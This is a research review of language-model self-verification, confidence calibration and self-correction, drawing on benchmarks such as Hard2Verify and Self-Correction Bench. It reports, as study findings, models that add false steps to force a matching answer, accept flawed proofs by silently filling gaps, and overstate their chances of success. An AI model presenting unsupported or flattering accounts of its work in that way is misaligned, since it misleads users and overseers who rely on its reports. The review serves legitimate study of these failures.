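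Part of the difficulty was matching the reference solution to a student's solution that used a different method. When GPT-4o first rewrote the reference to follow the student's method, it located 49.4% of the errors in the harder problems. But the maths-trained model Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worse on grade-school problems with the reference (30.4%) than without it (45.0%). When asked to correct a student's solution, it often left the first mistake in place and added false steps until the final answer matched. Across the six models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to locate the error.

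Models that reason before answering do better on much harder material. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 verifiers on 1,860 steps from solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians had graded each step. The main score, balanced accuracy, averages a verifier's accuracy on correct steps with its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a verifier that approves everything scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5% on single steps and 89.7% on whole solutions, but 70.6% when it had to identify the first error.

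Weak verifiers approved nearly everything, the opposite of GPT-4's failure on graph colouring. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56.2% on single steps, and its scores imply that it caught only about 14% of the faulty steps.

In 2026, larger models were far better than smaller ones at solving olympiad-level math problems, but their advantage in checking proofs was smaller. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on checking proofs at that level, and their average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. The smaller models were more likely to accept flawed proofs and to change their verdict when asked again.

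Naik and colleagues also found two common ways in which a model accepts a flawed proof. It may repeat the faulty reasoning and agree with it, or it may fill in a missing justification without reporting the gap. The wording of the request affected both. They used an automated search to find 12 specialised prompts for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of these prompts led the model to find the actual error. One prompt told the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. The result somewhat overstates how well the prompts work, because the search tuned them on the same 140 proofs and some of them also rejected many correct proofs. It still shows that a model may be able to detect an error that it misses when it is only told to check the proof.

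Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, found a similar effect with faulty questions. They inserted contradictions into tax problems, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately. The models could answer `null` if the facts didn't settle the tax due. The four most accurate models instead gave the answer to the original, consistent problem in 63–76% of cases. When asked in a separate prompt whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, the same models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. The experiment tested how well models check questions, not their own answers. It also didn't record the models' reasoning, so they may sometimes have noticed the contradiction while solving and picked one of the two facts.

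The layout of the reasoning also matters. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models write their reasoning as separate steps, each with a single observation, calculation or deduction. When an answer was wrong, the model looked for its first faulty step and restarted from the step before it. Depending on the model, 36–90% of these restarts went back far enough to remove the first mistake, compared with 17–67% when the reasoning was written as continuous text. Restarts that removed the first mistake were 2.7 times as likely to lead to a correct answer as those that kept it.

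These results soften Tyen and colleagues' conclusion, since some models can now often find their own errors. But Samanta and colleagues first used the correct answers to tell the models which solutions were wrong, and a model checking its own work doesn't have that information. They also used the combined judgments of three Claude models, rather than people, to determine where each error was.

### Self-verification and verification by other models

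A verifier is useful only if its approval makes an answer more likely to be correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured this for 37 open models on nine tasks. In their procedure, one model, the solver, keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. In the long run, the accuracy of the accepted answers equals the verifier's precision, meaning the share of the answers it accepts that are correct. The improvement is therefore:

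verifier gain = verifier's precision − solver's accuracy

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong answers, 66 of every 100 answers pass and 54 of those are correct. Precision is then about 82%, which is 22 points above the solver's accuracy. If the verifier instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers, 86 pass and precision falls to 63%, only 3 points above the solver's accuracy.

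Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a verifier in the same model family, and most from one in a different family. Stronger solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Across families, the gain was smaller when the solver and verifier tended to write similar solutions.

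The models with the most reasoning training gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already checked their answers while solving the problems. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. These phrases don't prove that the models really checked their answers, but if they did, that would also help explain why they accept so many of their own wrong answers. The first check would already have missed the remaining errors, and a second check by the same model would probably miss them too.

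*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found direct evidence of repeated errors in six small models that answer questions about medical images. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model wrote them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the model had written it itself.

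In a further test, the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier answer. When that answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time. The models had to read the same scan again and often misread it in the same way. Favouring their own text can't explain this, because they couldn't see that text. Jin and colleagues had more success when they turned the answer into a narrower question about one visible detail, which forced the model to gather evidence it had not used before.

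Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths problems than on tests of factual or scientific knowledge, as the complexity argument predicts. But the gains from self-verification were small on every task, even Sudoku, where each rule is easy to check.

### How far the argument holds

The first premise holds for problems such as graph colouring, where the answer contains everything needed to test it. Some evidence suggests that it also holds for models working from text alone. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, but its balanced accuracy in judging whole solutions was 78.2%. The two figures aren't on the same scale, since guessing scores 50% on the second. Still, the model could recognise many faulty solutions to problems it rarely solved.

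Whether checking improves accuracy depends on how many wrong answers a model fixes and how many right answers it spoils. When Samanta and colleagues let models judge their own answers, the models corrected 10.8% of the answers that started wrong and spoiled 3.9% of those that started right. At these rates, a model that starts with 60% accuracy would gain about 2 points, one that starts with 90% would lose more than 2, and the break-even point is about 73%. Stronger models probably have better rates, but this arithmetic helps explain how GPT-4 could become less accurate on maths problems that it already answered correctly 95.5% of the time. Checking also has to improve accuracy more than other uses of the same computation. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote over nine answers from GPT-3.5 reached 88.2% accuracy, while a debate between copies of the model that used the same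 number of answers reached 83.0%.

The second premise was false for GPT-4 on graph colouring. It holds to a greater degree for recent models, but it varies with the task, the prompt and whose answer the model is checking. The ability to run code changes what the premise requires. The whole check for the five-vertex graph, with E wrongly coloured red, is short:

```python
edges = ["AB", "BC", "CD", "DE", "EA", "AC"]
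colour = {"A": "red", "B": "green", "C": "blue", "D": "red", "E": "red"}
print([e for e in edges if colour[e[0]] == colour[e[1]]])  # ['DE', 'EA']
```

With this tool, the model only has to copy the edges and colours, state the rule correctly, run the program and read the result. The program compares the colours, which avoids the model's slips in doing so, but mistakes in how the model describes the problem can still make the result wrong. If the model left DE and EA out of the list of edges, for example, the program would print an empty list, which is a false pass.

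Code doesn't help much if the model can't express the requirement as a test. *ReFlect* (2026) compared nine ways of checking answers to complex reasoning problems, using two models of about 70 billion parameters. All nine had false-pass rates between 76% and 98%, including one that executed code. Another of the nine used the correct answers, which should never let a wrong answer pass, so the rates probably also reflect how the system used the checks. The problems were also hard for these models, which answered only about a fifth of them correctly in the code-execution version. For a rule as simple as the one in graph colouring, a model that can write and run three lines of Python can check its answer, though it may not do so.

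## Do models know when they are likely to be wrong?

Checking every output takes time and computation, so a model has to choose which ones to check. Choosing well requires telling doubtful answers from safe ones. If a model assigns the same confidence to every answer, that confidence provides no basis for running `status()` on one chess position rather than another.

### Calibration and discrimination

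Confidence is an estimate of the chance that an answer is right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

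Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model answers five questions:

| Answer | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Yes |
| B | 90% | Yes |
| C | 80% | No |
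| D | 70% | Yes |
| E | 60% | No |

Pairing each of the three correct answers with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in every pair except D and C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

This model is overconfident, with an average confidence of 79% and an accuracy of 60%. Lowering every confidence figure by 19 points would make the average match the accuracy but leave the AUROC at 0.83. A model that gave all five answers 60% confidence would have perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. Discrimination matters more than calibration for deciding what to check. If there were time to check only one answer, the model in the table would pick E and find an error, while the model that gives every answer 60% confidence would have to pick at random and find an error 40% of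 the time.

AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. If a test mixes trivial questions with impossible ones, almost any sensible confidence score will separate right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′. The ordinary d′ measures how well someone distinguishes right options from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as the observed ones. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. A value of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and a lower value means some of it was lost. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites M-ratios of about 0.85–1.05 for confidence based on token probabilities and 0.62–0.92 for confidence that models stated themselves, although the two ranges come from different models.

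### Ways to read a model's confidence

The claim that models mostly know when they are right goes back to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. According to Cacioli, they showed that models can distinguish questions they answer correctly from questions they don't. Later studies have read confidence in four main ways:

- Stated confidence: the model gives a number or a phrase such as "fairly confident".
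- Token probability: software reads the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer.
- Agreement across samples: the model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and the share of matching answers serves as its confidence.
- Probes: researchers train a small classifier to predict the model's success or consistency from its internal activations.

These methods often disagree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, sample agreement and probes in five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with the other two (correlation 0.086), which agreed moderately with each other. It had the lowest calibration error but was the worst at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. After rescaling,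 it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28% whether or not the answer was correct.

The models' stated confidence also changed with the form of the question. When rating their confidence from 0 to 100, they gave 90 or more in 87% of their responses. In a separate prompt, they could answer or pass, gaining one point for a right answer and losing two for a wrong one. Under these rules, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had claimed at least 90% confidence.

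Stated confidence and token probability also disagree in larger models, though less strongly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of about 0.3–0.4 between the two in four models, including GPT-4o.

Token probability depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers fixed and changed only that text. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Stated confidence scored 0.702, so whether it beat token probability depended on which text came before the answer.

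No method is best everywhere, but stated confidence often does badly. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.701 for a measure based on token probabilities and 0.805 for a probe. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions and found only weak correlations with correctness, 0.31 for sample agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence. With only 50 questions, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

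Agreement between a model's answers can also mislead, because the model may repeat the same mistake every time, as the models that misread medical images often did. A probe may learn which questions look hard rather than what the model knows. Ghosh and colleagues found that in 9 of 11 comparisons on factual questions, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as a probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked.

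Stated confidence may predict errors poorly partly because models are asked to rate their confidence rather than another quality, such as effort. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, effort, ability and other qualities. The best of these ratings had an average AUROC about 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence alone, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. That figure is inflated because the best rating was chosen after seeing the results, but self-rated effort was often the best predictor of failure, especially on reasoning tasks.

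### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

In Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, models answer 524 questions and choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. The questions cover six areas: learning, metacognition, social cognition, attention, executive function and asking for help. One question is whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. In five of the areas, the model also chooses whether to bet on each answer. The main score is the share of wrong answers the model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws. A model that withdraws 45% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones scores +40 points.

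In the sixth area, the model chooses beforehand whether to answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and earn half credit, or decline for quarter credit. The table shows five of the 20 models. The accuracy ranks exclude DeepSeek R1, which Cacioli treated as an outlier.

| Model | Accuracy rank | Withdrawal score | Answered directly, without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | +39.4 | 98.6% |
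| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | +31.6 | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | +27.9 | 98.6% |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | +1.5 | at least 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1.0 | at least 97% |

Eight models scored at least +15, so their decisions depended on whether their answers were right. The five models that kept nearly everything scored close to zero. DeepSeek R1 instead withdrew 91–99% of its answers, although nearly all the answers that Cacioli scored for accuracy were correct. Neither habit helps in choosing which answers to check. Six of the learning questions contained misleading options, and 17 of the models got all six wrong but kept and bet on every answer.

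The correlation between accuracy and the withdrawal score was 0.16, which suggests that the two were nearly unrelated, although Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and monitoring as largely inverted. The classification is also fragile, because each model received each question only once and moving the cut-offs by five points would reclassify about half of the models.

Cacioli also concludes that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 monitor their answers well but don't use that ability to seek help. The scoring could also explain why they don't seek help. A hint halves the credit, so answering directly gives a higher expected score whenever the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit in this part, so it may have been right to refuse hints.

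### Long reasoning and self-assessment

The two Qwen 80B models in the battery differ in whether they reason at length. The Think version ranked fourth for accuracy and had a withdrawal score of +1.5, while the Instruct version ranked twelfth and scored +29.5. Sha and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues summarise, also found that long reasoning improved answers but worsened self-assessment. Their experiments covered only digit-manipulation tasks.

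*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found instead that reasoning models were better calibrated than other models and that their calibration improved as they reasoned. Non-reasoning models also gave better confidence estimates, on both datasets and all three measures, after seeing three examples of slow, exploratory thinking. Qwen3 was better calibrated with its thinking mode on than with it off.

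The two sides measured different things. Reasoning may help a model state a more sensible number without making it more willing to withdraw a wrong answer. The Think and Instruct models also had different training, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference between them. DeepSeek R1 also reasons at length, but it withdrew almost everything, while Qwen Think kept almost everything. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that reasoning helps or harms self-assessment.

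### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Training can make a model's stated confidence a much better predictor of its accuracy. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined accuracy as the probability a model would assign to the correct option. Before training, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.04. After training, it was 0.73 on topics held out from the training data.

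The comparison exaggerates how much training changes what models say about themselves. The figure before training comes from numbers the models wrote, but the figure after training comes from a probe that Yax and colleagues trained along with additions to the model. With those additions switched on, the model could no longer answer the questions.

Yax and colleagues also found that the trained confidence often tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong, instead of accuracy. For one model trained on medical questions and tested on new medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions were more like the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. Models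 learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other subjects. They learned to track accuracy later, and only for questions close to the training data.

Other training methods have also carried over to new material. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports that training models on trivia questions alone improved their self-knowledge on grade-school science questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that its training method lowered the error in reasoning models' confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Neither result rules out Yax and colleagues' explanation, because a model that learned to track its own consistency would also improve on new material, though it would still miss the errors it makes every time.

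### Whether doubt changes behaviour

A model that predicts its own errors well must still act on those predictions. Most experiments on this step let the model abstain or delegate, both of which are simpler than running a check.

Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then asked them again with a fifth option to abstain. The second prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o was more likely to abstain on questions where its token probabilities had shown low confidence the first time. When its confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. Once the researchers accounted for confidence, a question's difficulty added little to predicting whether the model would abstain.

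To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without any change, on 66.5% when its activations were pushed towards a low-confidence pattern, and on 7.0% when they were pushed towards a high-confidence pattern. This is strong evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. The researchers found the patterns by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with cases where it preferred the answer only slightly, so the patterns may include a general tendency to abstain.

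Letting GPT-4o abstain when its confidence was low raised its accuracy on the questions it answered only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its wrong answers fell from 363 to 134, but its correct answers also fell, from 637 to 300. If GPT-4o had used the same rule to decide which answers to check, many of the answers it checked would have been correct.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, let models either answer each question or pass it to a teammate whose record they had seen. The goal was to get as many right as possible between them. Ackerman measured how much a model's choice depended on whether it had answered the same question correctly before, controlling for surface cues such as the question's length. On a scale where 1 is perfect, no model exceeded 0.3 on any of four question sets. When the measure used token probabilities instead of past correctness, the best result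 rose to nearly 0.5.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat both of its members, with gains of 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets. Some models tended not to delegate even to a teammate who had answered every question correctly. Their doubt may have had little effect because training had strongly inclined them to answer. Models also did worse in thinking mode, but they usually gave one option nearly all the probability, so there was little variation in confidence to compare with their choices.

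Agents, which do longer tasks, can be badly overconfident about their results. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. The agents' estimates before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews of the finished work, although the difference wasn't always significant. The agents were best calibrated when the prompt told them to look for bugs.

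In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested monitoring separately from control within a single solution. Four open models with about 7 to 15 billion parameters solved maths problems in steps and stated their confidence after each step. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, used the reference solutions to find the first wrong step. At that step, the models' average confidence that they were still on track ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors.

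Theron then replaced the confidence at the wrong step with either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. The models corrected their errors 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often after the low number than after the high one. But the low number also made models abandon correct steps, which reduced the share of problems they solved by up to 22.8 points. If a low number helped by 20 points at wrong steps and hurt by 20 points at correct ones, it would help overall only when more than half of the steps that received it were wrong.

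Theron concludes that these models fail mainly at detecting errors, since they can repair some of them when something else calls the answer into question. The models may still have had an internal sign of the error that their stated confidence didn't show. In other settings, models detect a problem but don't handle it well. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) found that when models answering from retrieved documents noticed a contradiction between the documents, they often still failed to give a safe answer. This gap between noticing and acting was wider in larger models. Prompting models to be more careful made them more likely to notice contradictions, but the effect on safety varied by model and was often harmful.

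## Errors that models correct in others' text and leave in their own

A model may leave an error in its output because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. If it computes 7 × 8 as 54 every time, rereading its work won't reveal the mistake, so it needs better arithmetic or a calculator. But if it answers 56 whenever someone asks and still leaves 54 in its own solution, it only needs a prompt to recheck that solution.

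A single uncorrected error doesn't show which of these is the case. To find out, an experimenter has to present the same error to the same model in a second setting, where the model might correct it.

### The same error in two places

A chat model reads a conversation as one text, in which special markers show where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user or the model. An experimenter who controls this text can write the start of the model's turn and let the model continue it, a technique called prefilling. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used prefilling to put identical errors in the user's message or in the model's own turn.

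In the simplest example, the question was 1 + 1. When the user's message contained both the question and the sentence "The answer is 3", the model replied that this was wrong and that the answer is 2. When the model's own turn began with that sentence, the model ended the turn without adding anything.

The benchmark has three sets of errors:

- 286 wrong answers to trivial questions like this one.
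- 1,313 solutions to grade-school maths problems, each with an error that GPT-4.1 inserted.
- 448 solutions to harder maths problems, with errors that language models made while solving them.

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determined whether each continuation reached the correct final answer. Tsui then defines the blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own turn ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

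For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 65.2% of the grade-school problems when the error was in the user's message, but only 1.9% when the error was in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.971, or 97.1%. A model that did equally well in both settings would have a blind spot of zero.

The ratio can make a small difference look large. On the harder problems, the same model corrected 18.1% of the errors in others' text and 2.0% of those in its own. This gives a blind spot of 88.9%, although the model failed to correct more than 80% of the errors in either setting.

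Besides who seems to have made the error, the two settings also differ in whether the model has to write a new reply. It must reply to a user's message that contains an error, and it can do so by solving the problem from scratch without noticing the error. If the error is in its own turn, the model can stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of role from that of the turn's position, and so makes claims about conversational role rather than authorship.

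### Results for inserted errors

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, but the models varied widely. When a wrong answer to a trivial question was in their own turn, Llama 4 Scout recovered 97.6% of the time, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with their thinking modes off, recovered 0.4% of the time.

Tsui tested only two closed models because most don't allow prefilling. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own turn, and a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Four open models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic puzzles and on tracking shuffled objects, so the effect isn't limited to maths.

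Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| Setting | Trivial questions | Grade-school maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's own turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
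| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

The word "Wait" doesn't identify the mistake, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. But it does suggest that there is a mistake, and every answer in this benchmark is wrong, so the model has no correct answers to spoil. In Theron's experiment, a sign of doubt also made models abandon correct steps. The 89.3% figure therefore doesn't estimate what would happen if a developer added "Wait" to every answer.

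### Errors the models made themselves

Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected in maths problems and factual questions. The formula doesn't work for these errors. Because they were chosen for being uncorrected, the models' accuracy in their own turn is zero, and any model that corrected even one error in the user's message would have a blind spot of 100%. Tsui instead showed each model its own errors in a user's message and counted how often it then gave the right answer. The models gave the right answer for only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and the source of the questions. Without the hardest competition problems, the rates for one of the maths collections were 10.5% to 12.5%.

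Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to correct, but some of the successes could be lucky second attempts at the problem. The remaining 90% or so could reflect missing knowledge or some other failure, and the experiment doesn't show which. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

A model could probably fix fewer of its own errors than tests with inserted errors suggest. An experimenter can insert an error into a problem that the model finds easy, but the model's own errors are concentrated in problems it finds hard. The cause of an error may also remain when the model rereads its work, as with the models that misread the same medical scan twice.

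In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found that models handled inserted errors very differently from natural ones. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. One-fifth of the training solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They then tested the models on new inserted errors and on natural errors made by copies of the same models trained only on correct solutions.

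On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural ones, which it had made itself. On multiplication, the Gemma model recognised 83% of inserted errors and 20% of natural ones. The inserted multiplication errors were realistic, since 10,000 random draws from the error generator reproduced at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context in a way that inserted errors don't. The Qwen model recognised 78% of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it wrote the same wrong step again.

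Tests that use inserted errors may understate the problem. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for software bugs and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. When the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

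This leniency was strongest when models judged something they had just generated, and it was weak or absent when the experimenters inserted text by another model or a person. Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference by itself. A test with inserted text can therefore overstate how strictly a model judges its own work.

### The shortage of corrections in training data

After training on general text, a chat model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. The people who write or select these examples prefer polished answers, which rarely contain a mistake followed by its correction. Tsui proposes that models don't correct their own errors because their training data contains few examples of self-correction.

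To test this, Tsui counted words and phrases that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in several training datasets. In five datasets for ordinary chat models, the median example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two datasets of reasoning written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. These counts are a rough measure, because reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers and "however" often has nothing to do with an error.

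Stronger evidence comes from a training experiment in which Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that contained errors and corrections. The model's average blind spot fell by 76.0%, and its accuracy on grade-school maths after an error in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the traces weren't about maths, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more maths. Tsui attributes a large share of the improvement to the corrections, based on a comparison run.

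The drop in the blind spot slightly overstates the improvement, because the model also became worse at correcting errors in the user's message on two of the three sets. On grade-school maths, its accuracy at correcting those errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The training experiment also tested only errors already in the benchmark. Wu and colleagues' models learned to recognise inserted errors but not natural ones, so the fine-tuned Llama might still miss many of its own errors.

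### An internal direction for whose turn it is

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two settings inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, or a vector. Tsui recorded the vector *h* at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the differences:

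*d* = average of (*h* in the model's turn − *h* in the user's message)

Tsui calls *d* the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of *d* while the model processes an error in its own turn makes its internal state more like the one it would have if the user had written the error.

When Tsui subtracted three times *d* at layer 13, Llama's accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, and Qwen's rose from 19.0% to 31.4%. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect. The direction computed from these problems also increased corrections on the harder ones. Moving the error to the user's message raised accuracy much more, to 65.2% for Llama and 89.5% for Qwen.

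Subtracting five times *d* helped Qwen more, raising its accuracy to 60.8%, but Llama did worse on trivial questions than it had with the smaller change. Llama also sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new model turn before correcting the error, as though replying to a user. This fits the idea that the direction encodes whose turn it is.

"Wait" seems to work differently. It greatly increased corrections, yet it moved the two models' internal states along *d* by an average of only 9% and 1% of the difference between the settings. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text that words like "wait" tend to come before a reconsideration, but hasn't tested this.

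### The "Spectral Origins" theory

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It represents the model's internal state after step *t* as a vector *hₜ*. A matrix *Jₜ* describes how a small change in the previous state alters *hₜ*, and the product of these matrices, *F*, describes how such a change carries through the whole text. The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of *F*. When *F* is applied repeatedly, any small change dies out if ρ is below 1, while some changes grow if ρ is above 1.

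According to the theory, a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. In that case, an error the model generates keeps affecting its later states, so the wrong continuation still looks likely. An error in the user's message enters as fixed text and supposedly doesn't build up this way.

Petrova and Vejsiu estimate ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two non-reasoning language models, which had blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%. They estimate ρ at 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models, which had blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. Any other property that separates reasoning models from non-reasoning ones would fit these four results equally well.

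The argument also doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain. The proof relies on a difference in how the error enters the two settings, but in Self-Correction Bench the experimenter writes the error in both, so it enters as fixed text each time.

The explanation of "Wait" is weaker still. Petrova and Vejsiu define a marker's sensitivity κ by how much it changes the internal state, and state that it triggers correction if and only if

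κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, for example, κ would have to exceed one-third. With ρ at 1 or above, the threshold is zero or negative, so any marker that changes the state at all would pass. The paper calls the threshold vacuous in that range, but its two non-reasoning models fall within it. To reproduce the effect of "Wait", the paper uses ρ = 0.95, a value at which the theory predicts no blind spot to remove. The proof also derives that κ must be *below* the threshold, then reverses the inequality with only an informal argument. The theory therefore doesn't explain why "Wait" works in models that have a blind spot.

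### Flagging an error and getting the answer right

A model can reach the right answer without mentioning an earlier mistake. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) therefore measured separately whether the model reached the right answer and whether it mentioned the mistake. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's written reasoning and kept the problems where the model didn't correct it. They then instructed the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result. In some versions, the model also saw an exact copy of the claim in a user's message, a calculator's output, or a block labelled as memory.

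Changing the apparent source of the claim raised the share of responses that explicitly rejected it by 23 to 93 percentage points. The increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. The table shows the results for two models on 30 maths problems each.

| Where the copy of the claim appeared | Qwen2.5-72B flagged it | Qwen2.5-72B's final answer was right | Llama-3.3-70B flagged it | Llama-3.3-70B's final answer was right |
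|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| User's message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Calculator's output | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
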